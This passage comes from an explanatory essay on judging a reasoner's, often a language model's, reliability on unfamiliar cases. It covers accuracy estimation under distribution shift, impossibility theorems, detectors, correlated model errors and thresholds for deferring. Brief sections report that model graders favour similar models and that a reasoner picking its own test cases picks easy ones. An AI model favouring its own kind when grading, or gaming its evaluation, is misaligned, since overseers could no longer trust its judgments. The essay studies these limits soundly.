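Importance weighting by symptom gives 69% in both situations, so that estimate is wrong if there is an outbreak. The old records and the new symptoms can't show which situation the hospital is in. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to prove that no method of estimating accuracy can work for both kinds of change.

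Sometimes cases differ in something the available data leave out. Two contract questions might have the same wording, for instance, but come from clients in different countries. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that changes in variables a language model can't capture from text can distort both the model's evaluation and its training.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

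Garg and colleagues developed another method, average thresholded confidence, which needs only the model's confidence in each new answer. If the model was right on 80% of old cases, they set a threshold that 80% of its confidence scores on those cases exceeded. The estimated accuracy in the new setting is the share of scores there that exceed the same threshold, so if 65% do, the estimate is 65%. In their tests on images and text, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the method only works if confidence falls along with accuracy. If the model is confidently wrong about new cases, the estimate will be too high.

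It is also possible to use the agreement between two models. Suppose both have accuracy *a* on yes-or-no questions and make errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Models that are 90% accurate agree 82% of the time, and models that are 70% accurate agree 58% of the time. Someone who knows the models do better than chance can therefore calculate their accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing any of the right answers.

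This method overestimates accuracy when the models share errors, because shared errors lower accuracy but raise agreement. Suppose both models give the same wrong answer to one new question in five, and each is independently right 90% of the time on the rest. Each model's accuracy is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. But they agree on all the questions with shared errors and on 82% of the others, or 85.6% overall. Working backwards from that agreement rate gives an estimated accuracy of 92%.

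A better version of the method, which doesn't assume independent errors, trains many copies of a model that differ only in their random starting points. On a given question, let *qₖ* be the share of copies that give answer *k*, and *rₖ* the chance that *k* is right. Two random copies agree with probability Σ *qₖ*², and one random copy is right with probability Σ *qₖrₖ*. The two probabilities are equal if *rₖ* = *qₖ*, meaning that an answer given by 70% of the copies has a 70% chance of being right. This only needs to hold on average over the new questions.

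That condition is calibration in the new setting. Garg and colleagues report that methods requiring it usually give poor estimates, because models calibrated on old cases are seldom calibrated on new ones. Agreement-on-the-line, a 2022 method cited in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), avoids the condition by comparing many models. It assumes that if agreement between pairs of models changes in a regular way from old cases to new ones, accuracy changes in the same way. It will fail if the models' errors are more alike on new cases than on old ones.

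### Why no method works without an assumption

All these methods can fail for the same reason. Suppose every old case has an odd number, and the right answer was always "no". The new cases all have even numbers. Their right answers could all be "no" or all be "yes", and the old cases are consistent with both.

The old cases with their answers and the new cases without them look the same in both worlds, so any method must give the same answers to the new cases in both. Each of those answers is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the method's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, and in at least one world it gets half or more of the new cases wrong.

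Estimates of accuracy have the same problem. A reasoner who says "no" to every new case is 100% accurate in the first world and 0% accurate in the second. Any estimate must be the same in both worlds, so it will be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them. More old cases, or more new cases without answers, wouldn't help, because the two worlds would still match.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) uses this construction to prove that unchanged right answers are not enough. No case changes its answer in either world, because no old case appears among the new ones. Requiring the old and new cases to overlap would rule out this exact example, but the same problem would arise in practice if even-numbered cases were so rare in the old setting that none appeared in the records. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner)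 later showed that even under strong assumptions, the number of cases required can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that importance weighting can make a reasoner worse. In a version of their example, old cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right answer is "yes" below 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "yes" above 0.9. The reasoner can only learn a single cutoff, answering "yes" below it and "no" above it. Across all old cases, the best cutoff is 0.7, which gives wrong answers only above 0.9.

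Suppose all the new cases lie above 0.9. Weighting makes only the old cases in that range count, so the reasoner learns to say "yes" to every case there. This reduces the error rate from 100% to zero if the right answers there are still "yes", but raises it from zero to 100% if they have changed to "no". The researchers also place old and new cases at slightly different points, as with the odd and even numbers, and get the same reversal without changing the answer to any individual case.

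They identify two conditions that are enough together. The old and new cases must be similar, and at least one rule the reasoner could learn must do well on both. Most people would bet that the even-numbered cases are also "no", because a single simple rule would then cover every case. That is often sensible, but it rests on a belief about the world that the data can't confirm.

Garg and colleagues similarly prove that, unless we restrict which classifiers we might have to evaluate, we can determine accuracy in the new setting only if our assumptions determine the right answers there. So in general, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best answers.

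Similar limits apply to detecting unfamiliar cases. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that if some cases could be either familiar or unfamiliar, no amount of training on familiar cases alone can guarantee that a detector gets as close as we like to the best possible performance, whatever unfamiliar cases turn up.

Whether a detector should flag a borderline case depends partly on how common unfamiliar cases are, and familiar examples contain no information about that. Suppose a borderline type makes up 10% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and that flagging a familiar case is as bad as missing an unfamiliar one. If half of all new cases are unfamiliar, then five out of six borderline cases are unfamiliar, and the detector should flag them. If only 5% of new cases are unfamiliar, then about one in five borderline cases is unfamiliar,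 and the detector should not flag them.

Detection can also be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors that have limited flexibility but can accept infinitely many cases as familiar. Their 2024 version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends the impossibility results to detectors judged by AUROC.

Fang and colleagues also show that detection is possible under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that we should expect different detectors for different situations rather than a universal one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They note that detection works reasonably well in practice, and show that several of the negative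 results become positive if the number of examples required can vary with the situation. Detection is then possible in more cases, but a judge still has no general number of examples that would be enough.

### How two recent methods perform when the cases change

Generating many answers to each question takes a lot of computation. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) introduces BASC, a method that requires less. The model answers each practice question twice, and BASC records only whether the two answers agree. From many such pairs, it learns to predict how often another answer would agree with the one it has. It then needs only one answer to each new question, and it never needs the correct answers.

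They tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some tests moved between groups of languages, and others moved between two sets of mathematics problems or among three sets of science and factual questions. The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Source of confidence | New languages | Other mathematics set | Other question set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
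| Model's stated confidence | 17.5 | 13.5 | 39.8 | 23.6 |
| Probability of the model's words | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 17.5 |
| BASC | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 | 11.0 |
| 100 repeated answers | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 |

BASC was the best method that needed only one answer per new question, although on mathematics it barely beat the probability of the model's words. When the practice and test questions came from different sets instead of the same one, its error about doubled from 4.6 points on mathematics and rose from 11.9 to 15.7 points on the other questions. The differences between the sets were fairly mild, since the models were still doing mathematics or answering short questions.

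Zollo and colleagues prove that BASC's predictions approach the true rate of agreement as practice questions accumulate, but only if the new questions come from the same distribution. Even then, the proof concerns agreement, not accuracy. For answers with a given confidence score,

calibration error ≤ |agreement rate − confidence| + |accuracy − agreement rate|.

BASC can reduce the first gap but not the second, which is large when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. The second gap probably explains much of the 14-point error that remained on the science and factual questions after 100 repeated answers.

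Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, studied detectors for unfaithful chains of thought, meaning ones that don't reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Their detector, SIFT, looks for signs of unfaithfulness in how a model's internal activity changes from step to step. These detectors don't show whether an answer is right, because faithful reasoning can still be invalid.

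SIFT's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.78 in the domain it had learned from. The average fell to 0.63 when the researchers moved it between school mathematics, competition mathematics, common-sense questions and a mixed set of hard problems. A separate comparison with other detectors gives 0.71 for new domains. Moving SIFT to a different model reduced the average to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

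A detector's performance in its own domain was also a poor predictor of how well it would transfer. The detector that edits the chain of thought and measures how the model responds had the highest AUROC in its own domain, 0.85, but only 0.61 in new domains. For another detector, which tracks how stable the model's attention is between steps, AUROC fell only from 0.77 to 0.72 in new domains, but to 0.48 in a new language.

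Mohammad and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the detectors' instability comes from random variation between training runs, not from changes in the cases. Their figures support this for only one of the six detectors, the one that tracks attention. In the other five, random variation accounts for about 30% or less, so averaging several training runs wouldn't remove most of their instability. Averaging is still worthwhile, and it brought a simpler detector almost level with SIFT on their overall measure of robustness.

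Anyone who depends on a detector should therefore ask for its results on cases like the new ones. Better still, they can find the right answers to some of the new cases, because only those answers differ between the two indistinguishable worlds. In the example with odd and even numbers, one answer would be enough to tell which world we are in. Real cases vary more, so estimating accuracy requires a larger random sample. If the lawyer pays a specialist to answer 50 of the new client's questions and the model gets 38 of them right, its accuracy on such questions is about 76%, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points.

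## Checking the conclusion independently and deciding whether to rely on it

A check is independent if whatever causes the reasoner's errors doesn't also cause errors in the check. A second doctor who reads the same mistaken lab report will probably make the same wrong diagnosis, however careful they are.

The value of a check depends on how often it would approve a wrong conclusion. Suppose a reasoner is right about 60 of 100 unfamiliar cases, and a checker approves 90% of the right conclusions. If the checker approves only 10% of the wrong ones, it approves 54 right conclusions and 4 wrong ones, so an approved conclusion has a 93% chance of being right. If the checker shares many of the reasoner's errors and approves half of the wrong conclusions, it approves 20 wrong ones, and the chance falls to 73%.

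The checks in this table run roughly from the most independent to the least.

| Check | How the reasoner's error could get past it |
|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | The formal statement doesn't match the question |
| Running code | The reasoner also wrote the tests, or nobody tested the case that fails |
| Prediction, then observation | The prediction would come true even if the conclusion were wrong |
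| Review by someone trained in the new domain | Both people rely on the same faulty records |
| A second model | Both models learned the same mistake from similar text |
| The reasoner's own review | The missing knowledge that caused the error also hides it |

The order can vary by case. For example, a good programmer's review may be worth more than tests a model wrote for its own program. The most independent checks also apply to the fewest questions. Nobody can write a formal proof that a patient has a rare illness, for instance.

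### Proofs, programs and predictions

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It applies fixed rules, so it rejects a false step even if the step seems right. Lean lets an author mark a step as unproved or add new assumptions, so a user should check the proof for both.

The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. One faulty translation omits the condition that the set isn't empty. The resulting statement is false, so it has no valid proof and the mistake will probably be noticed. Reversing the order of "there is" and "for every" is more dangerous. In the theorem, there is one point where the function is at least as high as at every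 other point. In the reversed version, for every point there is one where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because each point can be matched with itself. Lean would accept a proof of this version, and a reader could mistake it for a proof of the real theorem. In a pilot study on graduate-level mathematics, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

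A formal proof can also differ from the written argument it is supposed to verify. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the right factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the right factors and produced a valid proof. The Lean check therefore confirmed that the theorem was true, but not that the written argument was valid.

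Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires control over four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean version requires five. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's stronger estimate has to check it separately. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

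They also argue that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. A person can still check a particular statement. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so a human reader should check them first.

Running a program similarly shows what it does, whatever its author believed. The lawyer could ask a model to write a program that calculates filing deadlines, then compare the program's results with the dates in decided cases. If the model also invents the test cases, the program and the tests may contain the same misreading of the statute.

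Outside mathematics and programming, the best check is often to predict something that nobody has observed yet and that probably wouldn't happen if the conclusion were wrong. Suppose the consultant's diagnosis implies that the patient's fever will fall within two days. If that happens to 90% of patients with the illness but also to 80% of those without it, a diagnosis that had a 60% chance of being right has only a 63% chance after the fever falls. The manager should ask the consultant to write down in advance both the prediction and the result that would change the diagnosis. Whoever makes the prediction must also have no influence on the outcome, unlike the physician who spread typhoid while predicting it.

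If no such prediction is available, someone trained in the new domain can review the case. They have learned from cases the reasoner never saw, so many of their errors will have different causes. A solicitor who works with the relevant statute every week is a better reviewer than a more eminent one from another field. The reviewer should see the raw records before seeing the first conclusion. If both opinions depend on one laboratory result, repeating the test may be more useful than asking a third specialist.

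### Why a second model adds less than it seems

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one four-option multiple-choice test, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another test, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve, and that models grading answers favour models similar to themselves.

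Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 models that made rough numerical estimates for 529 questions. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possible mistakes, but removing them changed the models' average error by only 5.3%. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's average for the question, but different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Averaging repeated answers from one model therefore reduces the random variation but not the error it shares with other models.

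Another possible cause is that some questions have an especially plausible wrong answer. That would suggest the models are less alike in general, but it doesn't help the judge, because a second model that gives the same wrong answer still won't catch the error.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

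both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose the first checker accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, so the second checker misses about 25% of the first one's errors instead of 5%.

People often try to avoid this problem by choosing a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit is so small because the share in the formula also depends on how often each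 model is wrong, and a less similar checker may be less accurate.

Large panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%.

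Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes.

Sometimes every available model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 5.2%. This was more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models, though it rests on only 17 problems. On 7.9% of coding problems, every model failed. No method of voting or choosing among the models' answers could have solved any of these problems, but running the code revealed the coding failures.

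Asking a second model is still an easy way to find some errors. The lawyer could make the check more independent by giving the second model recent court decisions that the first didn't have. New evidence probably does more to keep the two models from making the same errors than choosing a model from a different company.

### The reasoner's own review and the premortem

A reasoner's own review is best at catching inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test scores to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. Since it was based only on that clinician's judgments, its advantage must have come from weighing the scores the same way every time. Reviewing a case again on another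 day may reduce the same kind of inconsistency, but it won't correct a method that is wrong for the new domain.

Kahneman and Klein report that experienced fire commanders usually consider a single plan, imagine how it would unfold, and change or drop it if they foresee a problem. This works because the commanders know how fires behave. In an unfamiliar kind of building, they would be checking the plan against the same patterns they used to make it, so they could miss its flaws.

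A premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed, can bring in more points of view. It is a more independent check when the participants have different training, since people with the same training tend to think of the same familiar failures. The hospital manager could invite a nurse who has cared for patients with the rare illness and a pharmacist who knows the proposed drug.

A premortem identifies reasons a plan might fail but doesn't estimate how likely failure is. The team can make it more useful by finding an early sign of each serious problem. For example, if the pharmacist worries about kidney damage, the plan should include a kidney test early enough to stop the drug.

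### Questions that allow no outside check

For some questions there is no proof, experiment or specialist with a record of right answers. Examples include whether a simulated mind has moral rights and which policy today would do the most good in three hundred years. People may have strong opinions about these questions, but they have never received the feedback that would show whether such opinions are reliable.

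Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, considers this a serious danger. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* holds that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, Dai discusses whether AI systems' philosophical competence will fall dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs answers that a program can check.

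Dai also argues that human judgment may be unreliable in novel situations, much as a model can fail outside its training distribution. People formed their moral intuitions in a narrow range of circumstances, and technology may create very different ones. Suppose a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. May its owner switch it off after saving it? What if the owner never intends to restart it, or identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Keeping the game running could also be wrong, because it uses resources that might do more good elsewhere.

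One critic replied that abstract reflection is the danger and that intuition protects against it. If someone's theory of society implies that a whole class of people should be killed, the feeling that this is wrong should stop them. Dai came to think that intuition and explicit reasoning should check each other. Such checks help only when the two fail for different reasons, and Dai acknowledges that wishful thinking can mislead both.

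Another researcher pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from those in which humans evolved, and that people can often tell when they don't understand something. Dai agrees that reasoning may eventually reach the right answers, given enough time and discussion, but expects many mistakes along the way, including persuasive but wrong arguments. The success of science supports the researcher's point only in part, because experiments corrected many of science's mistakes and we can't run experiments on these questions.

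A third objection is that people's values can't be wrong if there is no standard beyond those values. Dai answers that reactions to very strange situations may be close to random, and we needn't treat a random reaction as what someone really values. This seems right even without an objective morality, since a person can reject their first reaction after learning more.

A judge can still check parts of an answer to such a question. A long-range plan usually includes factual claims and shorter-term predictions that someone can test. Contradictions can also reveal errors when nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues presented models with pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of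 the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. It missed the rest because a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its true opposite is consistent.

### When to answer and when to defer

After these checks, the judge needs a rule for how sure is sure enough. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 4, and deferring, or passing the case to someone else, earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

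*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4.

This is positive only if *p* is above 80%. In general, if a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is *c* / (1 + *c*).

Consider again the reasoner who is right about 95% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, with one case in ten unfamiliar. The reasoner states 90% confidence every time, so anyone who believed that number would accept every answer. The average results are:

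- **Familiar cases:** 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75.
- **Unfamiliar cases:** 0.60 − 4 × 0.40 = −1.
- **All cases:** 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.575.

Now suppose a detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar cases, and the judge defers every case it flags. The remaining unfamiliar cases contribute 0.1 × 0.2 × (−1) = −0.02. If the detector also flags a share *f* of familiar cases by mistake, the average is

0.675 × (1 − *f*) − 0.02.

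| Policy | From familiar cases | From unfamiliar cases | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.675 | −0.100 | 0.575 |
| Use the detector, 5% false alarms | 0.641 | −0.020 | 0.621 |
| Use the detector, 15% false alarms | 0.574 | −0.020 | 0.554 |
| Defer exactly the unfamiliar cases | 0.675 | 0 | 0.675 |

The detector breaks even at a false-alarm rate *f* of about 12%, where 0.675*f* = 0.08. Because familiar cases are much more common, even a modest rate defers many of them. Among 100 cases, a 15% rate defers 13.5 familiar ones and loses about 10 points, while catching eight unfamiliar ones saves 8 points.

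Real detectors can be much worse than this. The image detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector that caught 40% of unfamiliar cases at the same false-alarm rate would raise the average here only from 0.575 to 0.581.

The decision can change with the mix of cases and with what happens to the deferred ones. If half the cases were unfamiliar, answering everything would lose an average of 0.125 per case, and even the detector with 15% false alarms would raise the average to 0.219. If the mix stays as it was but a specialist takes the deferred cases and earns an average of 0.5 on each after costs, a false alarm loses 0.25 instead of 0.75, and the same detector brings the average to 0.661. With such a specialist available, the judge should answer only if *p* is above 90%.

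### What a guarantee about abstention covers

Some methods guarantee a limit on the error rate among the cases a model chooses to answer. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, use one for language models that choose from a list of options, for instance to sort customers' messages. The method works in four steps:

1. Give each decision a risk score that is higher when the model seems less certain.
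2. Choose several possible cutoffs, from strict to permissive. The model will answer only if the score is below the cutoff.
3. Test the cutoffs in that order on cases with known answers. A cutoff passes if the results give 90% confidence that the error rate among answered cases is below the target.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last cutoff that passed. If none passed, answer nothing.

For a 10% error target, a cutoff can pass with 22 answered cases if all are right, or 38 if one is wrong. A 5% target requires at least 45 answered cases, all of them right. The guarantee holds only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, and Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts.

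The tests covered two Qwen models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, each trained three times. The nine changed settings included new subjects, different proportions of right answers, and reordered or reworded options. That gave 27 tests per model, all with a target error rate of 10%.

| Rule for answering | Smaller model: cases answered | Tests over target | Larger model: cases answered | Tests over target |
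|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets | 54% | 14 | 74% | 9 |
| Certified cutoff on the highest probability | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Certified cutoff on a learned risk score | 38% | 5 | 56% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33% | 4 | 60% | 6 |

Prediction sets did badly partly because their guarantee covers all cases together, not specifically the ones the model answers. The model lists enough options to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases, and it answers only if the list has a single option. If half of the lists have one option and all the lists that leave out the right option are among those, 20% of the answers will be wrong even though the guarantee holds.

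The learned risk score combined several signs of uncertainty, including the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. SHIFT-JEV added other signals and used a stricter cutoff for inputs that looked unfamiliar, but this made little difference. In a later analysis, applying the stricter cutoff to every input reduced the tests over target to three for the smaller model and two for the larger. Saeed and colleagues say this result still needs confirmation on new data.

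At a 5% error target, the full system never exceeded the limit, but only because it answered none of the smaller model's changed cases and just 1.4% of the larger model's. An error rate among answered cases means little unless we also know how many cases the system answered. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, the models should have abstained every time, but both still answered about 60% of the time.

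Monitoring can show that a guarantee no longer applies, but different kinds of change need different monitors. When the change was in how often each answer was the right one, monitors based on confidence or on distance from familiar cases raised an alarm in at most 1% of trials. Simply comparing how often the model gave each answer detected the change in 95% to 99% of trials.

Even without any shift, an average guarantee can allow poor answers to unfamiliar cases. The reasoner that is 95% accurate on familiar cases and 60% accurate on unfamiliar ones is wrong 8.5% of the time overall, so it could answer everything and still meet a 10% error target. A judge worried about a particular kind of case should ask for a guarantee based on cases of that kind.

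### Between relying on a conclusion and rejecting it

Someone who can't rely on a whole conclusion may still be able to rely on part of it. Suppose the model's prediction that a client will win depends on three steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. The whole argument has only a 73% chance of being right, which is below the 80% threshold. But the lawyer may only need to know today whether the deadline has passed. If that depends on just one of the three steps, she can rely on that step and send the other two to a specialist.

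The judge needs less confidence to act on a conclusion when the action can be reversed. If a wrong answer loses 1 instead of 4, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%, and acting on a conclusion with a 60% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2. While the patient waits for a genetic test, the hospital manager might approve a treatment that doctors can safely stop after two days. This reduces the loss only if someone checks on the patient and has the authority to stop the treatment.

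The judge can also test the reasoner in the new domain before relying on it there. The reasoner records an answer to each unfamiliar case, a specialist makes the actual decision, and the judge compares the two once the right answer is known. Eleven right answers in a row, or 17 out of 18, would give 90% confidence that the reasoner's accuracy on such cases is above 80%. The judge should fix the number of cases in advance and choose them at random, because a reasoner who picks which ones to answer will probably pick the easy ones.
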